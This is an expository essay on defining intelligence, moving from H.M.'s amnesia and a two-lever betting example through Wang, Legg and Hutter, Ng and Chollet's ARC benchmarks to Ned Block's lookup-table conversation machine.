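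His decisions outside the testing room were also much worse than you would expect from his IQ. He could not be trusted to find his way home alone, and his mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. Under an action-oriented definition that covers a wide range of situations, he would therefore count as much less intelligent than a man with the same IQ and a normal memory. Because his failure to learn made him choose badly, the definition would not need a separate clause about learning.

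### What amnesic patients can still learn

H.M. could still learn some things. When Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having done it before. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that he could acquire new motor skills, showed some evidence of perceptual learning, and retained something of very simple mazes. According to MIT News, he drew the floor plan of his house in 1966, which greatly surprised the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin.

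Researchers often treat H.M.'s star tracing as evidence that skill is separate from knowledge of facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes this, because H.M. received spoken instructions every time and could use them while he traced. On that interpretation, the experimenter supplied part of what he needed to improve each day. But he also had the instructions on the first day, so they can't explain why he did better on the third.

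Gambling studies test decision-making more directly. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks. Some decks give large rewards but even larger losses over time, while others give small rewards and smaller losses. Healthy people gradually come to prefer the better decks. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with damage to the hippocampus did not, even when they drew cards one right after another and so had little time to forget. However, their amnesia did not prevent all learning from results. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites studies in which such patients succeeded at other complex tasks, such as learning to predict the weather from cards.

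Amnesia may also affect decisions that require no new learning. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, six amnesic patients with intact verbal reasoning and IQ differed from healthy people in the timing of choices that depended on how much they valued each option. So we can't assume that an amnesic patient decides normally and only lacks the ability to learn. An invented gamble separates deciding from learning more clearly.

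### Two levers

A player has ten pulls on two levers. One lever pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A fair coin toss decides which side gets the good lever, and the player does not see how the coin lands.

The simplest policy is to pull left every time. Left is equally likely to be the good lever, which wins 9 times on average, or the bad one, which wins once on average, so the expected number of wins is 5.0.

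Another policy is to pull left once, then stay with left for the remaining nine pulls if it wins and switch to right if it loses. The first pull wins half the time. The player ends up on the good lever with probability 0.9, because a good lever wins nine times in ten and a bad one loses nine times in ten. Each of the remaining pulls therefore wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88 wins, nearly three more than with the fixed policy.

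If the player already knows that left is the good lever, the order reverses. The fixed policy averages 9.0 wins. The learning policy averages 0.9 + 9 × 0.82 = 8.28, because the good lever fails on the first pull one time in ten and the player then abandons it.

This gives the defender of an action-oriented definition a good reply to the learning objection. A measure that scores a system in one familiar situation can rank a fixed rule above a learner. Legg and Hutter point out that in any one environment another agent may do better than an intelligent one, especially early on, while the intelligent one is still learning. But if the system starts in ignorance and has to do well in many possible situations, learning is part of deciding well, and the score includes its benefits. Better learning also earns a higher score. A player who weighs the results of all pulls so far can expect about 8.38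 wins, the most any policy can achieve when starting in ignorance.

The reply depends on how we weight the situations. "Always left" beats the policy that learns from one pull if the probability that the left lever is good is above 0.9. If we consider only these two arrangements, Legg and Hutter's formula would have to give the one with the good lever on the left more than nine times the weight of the other. The formula halves an arrangement's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, so the first arrangement's description would have to be at least four bits shorter. That seems unlikely for two arrangements that are mirror images, though a strange enough choice of universal computer could produce such a difference.

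### Levers that swap

Wang might not be impressed by a policy that learns from one pull, because its behaviour never changes afterwards. A player could keep learning by staying after every win and switching after every loss. This works equally well while the levers stay where they are, because the latest result correctly identifies the good lever nine times in ten, whichever lever the player has just pulled. Every pull after the first therefore still wins with probability 0.82.

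The two ways of learning come apart if the levers secretly swap after the fifth pull. A player who settled on a lever after the first pull is now probably on the bad one and stays there. A player who responds to every result usually loses the sixth pull and then switches. The expected numbers of wins are:

| Policy | Good lever unknown | Left known to be good | Good lever unknown, levers swap after pull 5 |
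|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Learn from the first pull only | 7.88 | 8.28 | 4.68 |
| Learn from every pull | 7.88 | 8.28 | 7.24 |

With the swap, learning only once is slightly worse than not learning at all. In Wang's sense, the player still adapted on the first pull, because the choice followed from the evidence so far. Under an action-oriented definition, the policy scores low in this game and higher in games where the levers stay the same. If we include enough changing environments, the definition will favour systems that keep learning, which is much of what Wang wanted.

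Wang doubts that Legg and Hutter's formula can represent such changes. The formula treats an environment as a computable probability distribution, which Wang takes to mean that an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. This seems to be a mistake, because in the formula what happens next can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The sum therefore includes environments where the levers swap after five pulls or wear out with use.

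Wang's other objection, that the formula sets no limit on computation, is stronger. People don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best. A player with unlimited memory could replace all learning with stored answers.

### The same game from a table

A finite table can reproduce any deterministic policy, and this game is small enough to count the rows. Each past pull was left or right and won or lost, which makes four possibilities. There is 1 possible history before the first pull, 4 before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 262,144 before the tenth, for a total of 349,525. Suppose we write "left" or "right" next to each history, following the rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. A machine that looks up the current history will then make the same choices as the player who learns from every pull, and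 will win 7.88 times on average, or 7.24 if the levers swap.

The machine would never use most of these rows. The rule and the results so far determine which levers it has pulled, so only 1,023 of the histories can occur. The policy that learns only from the first pull needs three entries, one each for no result yet, a first win and a first loss.

A score of 7.88 therefore shows that a system's choices depend usefully on its experience, but not that the system worked anything out during the game, since whoever filled in the table could have done all of that beforehand. This limits the reply to the learning objection, because on a measure of decisions, a system that gets the benefits of learning in some other way scores the same as one that learns.

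If keeping a record that affects later choices counts as learning, then the machine learns, because it has to record its pulls to find the right row. But learning is then a very modest requirement, and a machine that remembers only whether its first pull won would meet it.

It is also hard to find a stricter requirement that excludes the table but keeps the rule. Both fix in advance what to do after every possible result. The rule is much shorter, and it still applies on an eleventh pull, which the table doesn't cover. But if a third lever appeared, neither would specify when to try it, while most people would probably try it.

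Even NARS, a reasoning program that Wang designed, has a fixed part. Its rules of inference are built in, while its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and remain open to revision. So NARS and the lever table differ largely in how much they can change with experience, and in what kinds of new task they can then take on. Ten pulls on two levers are too few to reveal this difference, but we could look for it by giving both systems tasks that nobody had prepared them for.

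### A language model that cannot learn

In *On the definition of intelligence* (2025), Kei-Sing Ng disagrees with Wang that intelligence requires learning. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to generate further examples of a concept when given some examples of it. If people can't reliably tell a program's pictures from genuine frames in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, the program is intelligent with respect to that style. The definition also covers decisions, because Ng treats a choice that serves a goal as an example of the concept "goal-achieving behaviours".

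To make this exact, Ng compares the given examples S with the generated ones Ŝ:

$$\Delta=\sup_{f\in F}\left|\,\sigma(\{f(x):x\in S\})-\sigma(\{f(x'):x'\in \hat S\})\,\right|$$

F is a set of judges. Each judge f gives every item a mark between 0 and 1, and σ combines the marks into one score, for instance by averaging. Δ is the largest gap that any judge finds between the two sets. The system is intelligent with respect to the concept, within a tolerance ε, if Δ is no larger than ε.

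The formula does not include learning, and Ng gives a counterexample to the idea that it should. The example is a large language model that consistently answers some class of problems correctly, with its parameters (the numbers set by training) fixed and its computation fully deterministic. Ng says this system clearly cannot learn, because it cannot update its internal state, but is still intelligent within its domain. In Ng's framework, the ability to learn concerns how Δ changes over time.

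The counterexample does not quite work as it stands. A language model's output depends on all the text in its prompt, which can include what happened earlier. If someone describes the lever game to the fixed model and adds the result after every pull, the model can switch levers after a loss without any change to its parameters. Ng cites "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", a paper by Brown and colleagues whose title refers to the way such models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. So Ng has shown that intelligence does not require a system to change its parameters, which is weaker than showing that it does not require learning.

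We can repair the example by clearing the prompt after every question. The model then starts each problem afresh, as H.M. did with his jigsaws. It could still solve difficult problems, and many people would call it intelligent for that, which supports Ng on single problems. But it would do badly in the lever game. Without a record of earlier pulls, it gets the same prompt each time and, being deterministic, always chooses the same lever, so it wins 5.0 times on average. The model's abilities also came from training, as H.M.'s came from what he learned before 1953. Both cases suggest that a system can stay intelligent after it stops learning, but they are not evidence that it could have become intelligent without ever learning.

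Ng also accepts systems that rely heavily on memorisation or on trying every possibility, provided that their outputs fit the concept, and says that people often underestimate how much memorising matters. If a system returns the examples it was given, S and Ŝ are identical and Δ is zero for every set of judges, so by Ng's formula an ideal photocopier would be perfectly intelligent with respect to any document. Ng could add a requirement that the outputs be new, but the formula does not include one. A definition this permissive is weak support for the claim that learning is unnecessary, because it also leaves out nearly everything else that people associate with intelligence.

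Later in the paper, Ng draws a more useful distinction between synchronic capability, the range of concepts a system can handle well at a given time, and diachronic capability, its ability to move from competence in one set of concepts to competence in another. Wang reserves the word "intelligence" for something close to diachronic capability. Ng uses it for what a system can do now, and says that measures of how efficiently a system acquires skills, such as Chollet's, assess a separate dimension. They therefore disagree partly about which ability to call intelligence. H.M. kept most of his synchronic capability but lost much of his diachronic capability, and Scoville and Milner recorded the two separately, as an IQ of 112 and a memory quotient of 67.

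## The ARC puzzles: measuring how efficiently a skill is learned

Psychologists could test H.M.'s ability to learn separately from his IQ, but most tests of AI systems measure only how well a system performs when tested. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that this is the wrong thing to measure and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. He also published a set of puzzles to measure this efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

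By this definition, good decisions are a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. A chess program may play well because it learned quickly or because its designers worked on it for years, and we can't tell which from its moves.

### Buying skill

Chollet's main argument is that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task without making it any better at unfamiliar ones. One way is to write the knowledge in by hand. An engineer who solves an IQ test item and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but Chollet holds that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

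The other way is to add data. Chollet describes a hashtable, a kind of lookup table, that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it can play any video game well. More data lets the table cover more situations, but it gets no better at handling situations unlike its data, because that depends only on its fixed rule for judging similarity. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

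Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with other tasks.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet turns the definition into a formula for the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks. With the subscripts simplified, it is

$$I=\underset{T\in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

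- The scope is the set of tasks T over which the formula averages. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value we place on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p is its probability. Training that falls short adds nothing, so a system that succeeds only half the time loses credit.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the task's shortest solution that is still missing if we have the system as it was before training and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.
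- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale.

Chollet measures these shares by the lengths of shortest programs, or Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use for their weights. In an invented example with ω, θ and p set to 1, two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach the required skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first needs 0.5 units of experience and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, while the second needs 1.1 units and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

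A machine that already holds a full table of answers to the lever game scores close to zero, however often it wins. Its priors are close to 1, and hardly any of the solution is missing, so the generalisation difficulty is close to 0. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's can give different scores to this table and a thinker with the same policy, because it also depends on what the system contained at the start and what it went through afterwards. As a result, nobody can work out the score from behaviour alone.

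The formula does not penalise storage as such. Chollet imagines a program that learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that keeps both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than the simplest summary of the past, which is a further reason to doubt Legg and Hutter's emphasis on simplicity.

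Chollet also rejects their single scale for all possible agents. People find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. Since human intelligence is specialised, Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

### A grid puzzle without instructions

In one of Chollet's sample puzzles, the test taker has to work out that the task is to complete a symmetrical pattern. She sees three pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and its correct output, and then has to produce the output for a new input. In a one-row version, the input might be red, blue, green, green, blank, red, and the answer would put blue in the blank cell.

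The format resembles Raven's matrices, but there are no options to choose from. The test taker decides the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell. She has three attempts, and only an exact match counts. Even if she knew the grid was three by three, ten possible colours would allow a billion different answers.

Several features of the set make stored answers less useful. Each of the 1,000 tasks is unique and comes with only about three examples, and 200 of the tasks stayed private. People made most of the tasks by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them. The tasks draw only on knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as object persistence, small numbers and basic geometry.

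Chollet warned that the tasks might still overlap enough to allow a shortcut, and planned competitions to find one. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, reports this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5%. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original tasks.

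The foundation believes that some of the progress AI companies then made on both sets came from training on ARC data or similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. This repeats the hashtable strategy, but stores ways of reasoning instead of answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 translated the numbers in a grid into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC data, but we cannot tell from this how much that raised its score.

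### From answers to actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, takes an action, sees what has changed and acts again. The actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

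The score for a level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median number for people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 gets full credit, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The official test stops an agent at five times the human number. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people, and later levels count for more.

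Every action counts the same, whether the player is finding out what a key does or carrying out a plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as a quadratic penalty on unguided exploration. The human count h also includes exploratory actions, so an agent loses credit only if it needs more actions in total than people did.

The score does not count reasoning between actions. An agent could work through every possible path in its own model of the game, and only the path it then took would count. The score therefore penalises brute force in the game but not in the agent's reasoning.

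These rules bring ARC close to the action-oriented definition that Chollet's proposal was meant to replace, because the score depends only on which actions the agent chooses. The game is unfamiliar and wasted actions lower the score, so an agent has to learn quickly to choose well, much as in the lever game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, even treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, which is reasonable only for agents that start with similar knowledge.

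### The scores

Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). With the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations.

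| Test | Date | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | General-purpose model | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model | Competition winner, private tasks | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Best model at release | 0.50% |
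| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Tufa Labs | Competition winner | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The 0.50% figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper, and the September scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI itself reported Astra's 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The December results come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which also reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

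Both September tests of ARC-AGI-3 used the same Astra model, so better use of memory and context accounts for most or all of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

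Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's record depends on "heavy prompt optimization" and on software that rival developers cannot use. The adapter makes it harder to compare companies, so ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test. But according to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's own earlier work and does not supply hints about the games. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter may be the fairer condition for comparing the model with them.

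### Learning or preparation?

The foundation released a program that gets a perfect score on the 25 public games by replaying a stored list of human players' moves. For this reason, the foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. Replay doesn't work in a game that nobody has recorded, so Astra's scores on the private games are much better evidence of learning.

Astra's play supports this. With the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also kept notes on each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. These results contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI systems would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

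However, preparation can also raise scores on unfamiliar games. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A company could also train a model on thousands of invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. That model would not have seen the private games, but they would be less unfamiliar to it than to a person taking the test.

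In Chollet's formula, everything Astra learned before its first move is part of its priors, and what it learned during the game is its experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares how much experience Astra and people needed, but does not measure their priors. A high score shows that Astra learned these games efficiently given its preparation, but not that it would rank above people by the full formula, which also divides by priors.

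ARC Prize says that Astra surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency, and that this is meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed goals and deterministic rules, and most of what people learn to do has neither.

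### Unequal starts and uneven learning

Chen objected in January 2026 that defining intelligence by learning efficiency wrongly assumes that the agents being compared have equal prior knowledge, equal hardware, and unlimited data and computing resources. This misreads Chollet, who complains that developers can give a system skill just by supplying unlimited data, and whose formula divides by priors and experience because systems have different amounts of them.

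Part of the criticism still stands. Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A model trained on vast amounts of text and a member of the public do not have similar priors. The formula also leaves out computing effort, though Chollet suggests that researchers could add it, along with time, energy and risk. Including computing effort would make a large difference here, because Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A defender can publish the cost next to the score, as ARC Prize does, but has no rule for combining the two.

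Chen also points out that nobody learns at a constant rate. Suppose one student takes 10 hours to master 90% of a subject and 40 hours to master 99%, while another takes 20 and 25. Chollet's answer would be to fix the level of skill in advance and compare how much experience each student needs to reach it. The first student is then the more efficient learner at 90%, and the second at 99%. This removes the ambiguity, but the ranking depends on a threshold that Chollet himself calls subjective.

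Chen's most direct appeal to ordinary usage is that children learn better than adults, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender could reply that children are better at learning only some things, such as languages, and that the scope should include many others. But the formula also counts what adults already know against them. An adult who picks up a new card game quickly because she has played dozens of others gets less credit than a child who learns it equally fast without that background. That makes sense for a measure of learning ability, but in everyday speech people usually count what someone already understands as part of her intelligence.

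## Ned Block's conversation machine: every answer looked up

Chollet's formula gives a ready-made table of answers a score close to zero, but a definition based on decisions alone counts the table as intelligent if it yields good choices. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument against counting such a table as intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject by looking up every reply, and concludes that it has no intelligence.

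Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy sketched the idea in 1956, before Block's paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes their remark that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Alan Turing's definition of thinking, but "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". Block worked the argument out in far more detail and defended it against many objections. Philosophers later nicknamed the machine Blockhead, and a 2019 volume of essays on Block's work is titled *Blockheads!*.

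### The definition that Block attacks

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Someone could define intelligence as passing this test. Block repairs that definition several times before attacking it, so that his objection doesn't depend on a fault that is easy to fix.

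One fault is that a machine typing random letters has a tiny chance of producing perfect replies, so a definition has to depend on how a system would reply in general. Another is the reliance on a judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can say which replies are sensible. An intelligent person may also be paralysed or play dumb, so Block requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, which such a person still has.

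Under the repaired definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This is close to an action-oriented definition, since a reply is an action and a sensible reply is a good choice. It also covers every possible conversation, much as Legg and Hutter's formula covers every environment in its set.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, while Legg and Hutter measure degrees of it. Block's objection applies to both uses, because Legg and Hutter's formula gives a lookup table the same score as a person with the same policy. Anyone who takes a high score to mean high intelligence therefore has to call the table highly intelligent, even if they agree that Blockhead doesn't think.

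### Aunt Bertha's replies

The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour and the set of characters is limited. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists every one in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes them as a particular person might, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.

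The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one again and types its fourth sentence. If the judge asks about opera and then asks "Why?", the machine retrieves a reason for Aunt Bertha's opinion of opera, because the team wrote that reply for this exact sequence of remarks. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

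If the team has done its job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, and the definition counts it as intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing inside the system, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Psychologism is only the claim that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour. It doesn't require all intelligent behaviour to come from the same kind. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, until psychologists discover that Martian minds use quite different mechanisms from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent on those grounds.

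### From replies to actions

A definition of intelligence by decision-making covers much more than conversation, so Block has to show that a table could also control a body. This is difficult because light, sound and pressure seem to vary continuously, so a table would have to list infinitely many situations.

Block answers that small enough differences have no effect on what anyone does. Suppose that a surface covering your sense organs rounded a stimulus of 0.111… units to 0.11. If the rounding were fine enough, you would act exactly as before, but only a finite number of stimulus series could reach you in a given time. He relies more on a second argument, which needs no facts about physiology. He imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. They can receive only finitely many series of pictures in a lifetime, but nobody would call them unintelligent for that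 reason. Programmers could in principle write an action beside each series, and a robot that followed the list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation. The two-lever table was a small example of such a list.

Such a table would be even larger than one for conversation. An eye with only 100 dots, each either on or off, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. At ten pictures a second, it can produce about 10³⁰¹ different sequences in one second.

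It is less clear that the robot would be making decisions. On the reading of "decision" that worked best for puzzle-solving, a system has to compare several options, and a tree with a single stored reply at each point gives it nothing to compare. The version that picks among stored conversations has options, but it chooses one at random without comparing them. A definition that uses "decision" in this sense therefore excludes Blockhead. Excluding it this way means accepting Block's main point, because we have to know how the machine works to see that it compares nothing. His argument counts fully against definitions like Legg and Hutter's, which are based only on the policy.

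### How fast the table grows

Block roughly estimates the size of the table. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, and Block arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

The tree needs fewer entries because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's 50 sentences create new branches. The table below shows how many replies it would need for the judge's last remark alone, using Block's figure of 10¹⁵ possible sentences and an invented figure of one million, which might apply if the test allowed only a very restricted vocabulary.

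| Remarks by the judge | 10¹⁵ possible each time | One million possible each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁷⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 9 | 10¹³⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |
| 21 | 10³¹⁵ | 10¹²⁶ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |

Restricting the vocabulary delays the growth but doesn't stop it. Every further remark still multiplies the size of the table by a million.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) limits the conversation's length in bits, so he doesn't need to count sensible sentences. People judge each other to be conscious after talking very briefly, perhaps for only a few seconds, so *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for everything two people would realistically exchange before one was convinced that the other was conscious. Aaronson then imagines a table that lists every possible conversation history up to that length, with the second person's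 next action beside each one.

The limit on length makes the table finite. A message of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so there are about 2 to the power of 10²⁰ histories, a number with about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. Aaronson also cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. Even with a single bit per row, the table would pass that limit once the conversation reached 406 bits, or about 50 typed characters at eight bits each. Most of the rows would contain nonsense, but on Block's figures the sensible remarks alone would exceed the limit by the judge's ninth turn.

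The table grows exponentially, doubling with each extra bit of conversation. If a program works out its replies and simply keeps a record of what both parties have said, the record grows by only one bit for each extra bit of conversation. Turing expected that a machine with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would be able to play his game well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

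### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Some critics see little point in judging a machine that could never exist. Shieber quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who regretted that philosophers had responded to Turing by arguing endlessly about "imaginary counterexamples". Dennett considered Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

A reasonable argument supports this impatience. Our sense of what a list can do comes from telephone directories and phrase books. Nobody has used a list with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, and we may call it stupid because we are picturing a much smaller one.

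In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber reports calculating that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds, based on the capacity of space and time to hold and carry information. In the supplement to his paper, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), the maximum length depends on the radius of the machine's storage and on how densely it can pack information. More storage helps little, because if each extra bit of conversation doubles the table, then doubling the radius, which gives eight times the volume, makes room for only three more bits.

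Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He takes the definition to be a claim about what intelligence is, so one possible case of a system that fits the definition without being intelligent is enough to refute it. It also doesn't matter that nobody could fill in the table. Pruss (2024) imagines a person called Alice and argues that if there is a fact about what she would say to each question, a list of her answers is possible, even if we don't know what she would say.

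Block adds that the machine might even be physically possible, since the tapes could fit inside a head if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible. His main argument doesn't depend on this speculation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) cites a stronger objection by Ian Parberry, that computation takes some resources in every possible world. Parberry was objecting to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages by following a book. The man would take far too long to find his place in the book. But Block only needs computation to take far fewer resources than it does in our world, which is logically possible.

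We can partly answer the worry about intuition by starting with a small table. A table covering a conversation of two short remarks could exist, and hardly anyone would say that it thinks. Extending it to three remarks adds rows, but the machine still only finds the matching row. Anyone who believes that the full table thinks has to explain how more rows could turn retrieval into thought. Size may still matter as evidence that a real system must be doing something other than retrieval.

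A few critics doubt that the table would behave like a person even if it existed. The AI researcher Hector Levesque mentions one such objection, by Savova and Peshkin, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). They argue that nobody could fix sensible answers in advance, because those answers depend on a changing natural and social environment. Block had considered a similar case, in which someone asks the machine about the latest events in the Middle East. He replied that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, since such a person could still be intelligent.

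The table also ends after an hour, while a person could go on. Block points out that people die, so no human could pass a five-hundred-year test, and that programmers could make the table long enough to cover a human lifetime. A defender of the behavioural definition might say that people could continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. Block accepts that this may be true and that it is a real difference from the table. But to state it, the defender has to distinguish memory, motivation and language processing inside a person, and so can no longer define intelligence by behaviour alone.

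### Where did the table come from?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked where the conversation table came from. Sensible replies to 10⁷⁵⁰ different conversations do not appear by themselves, so it seems that a great deal of thinking must have gone into the table before anyone used it. A defender could then say that sensible behaviour still indicates intelligence, but that the intelligence was in whatever produced the table.

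Block agrees that the programmers did the thinking. If the machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the tape, and the others may say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever."

Block argues that this does not rule out intelligence in every machine that people program. He says an intelligent machine would probably contain general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its designers would have made it intelligent, but they would not have thought of its particular answers, just as parents do not think their children's thoughts. FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN fall somewhere between such a machine and the lookup machine, because their designers supplied the rules but not the answers to particular items.

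Block sees a difference between the table and a radio that carries the programmers' voices. A person who answers you over a two-way radio has to hear your question first, so the radio itself has no capacity to answer. The programmers never hear the judge, and may have died long before the conversation begins. The capacity to reply therefore belongs to the machine, and the definition that Block attacks requires only that capacity.

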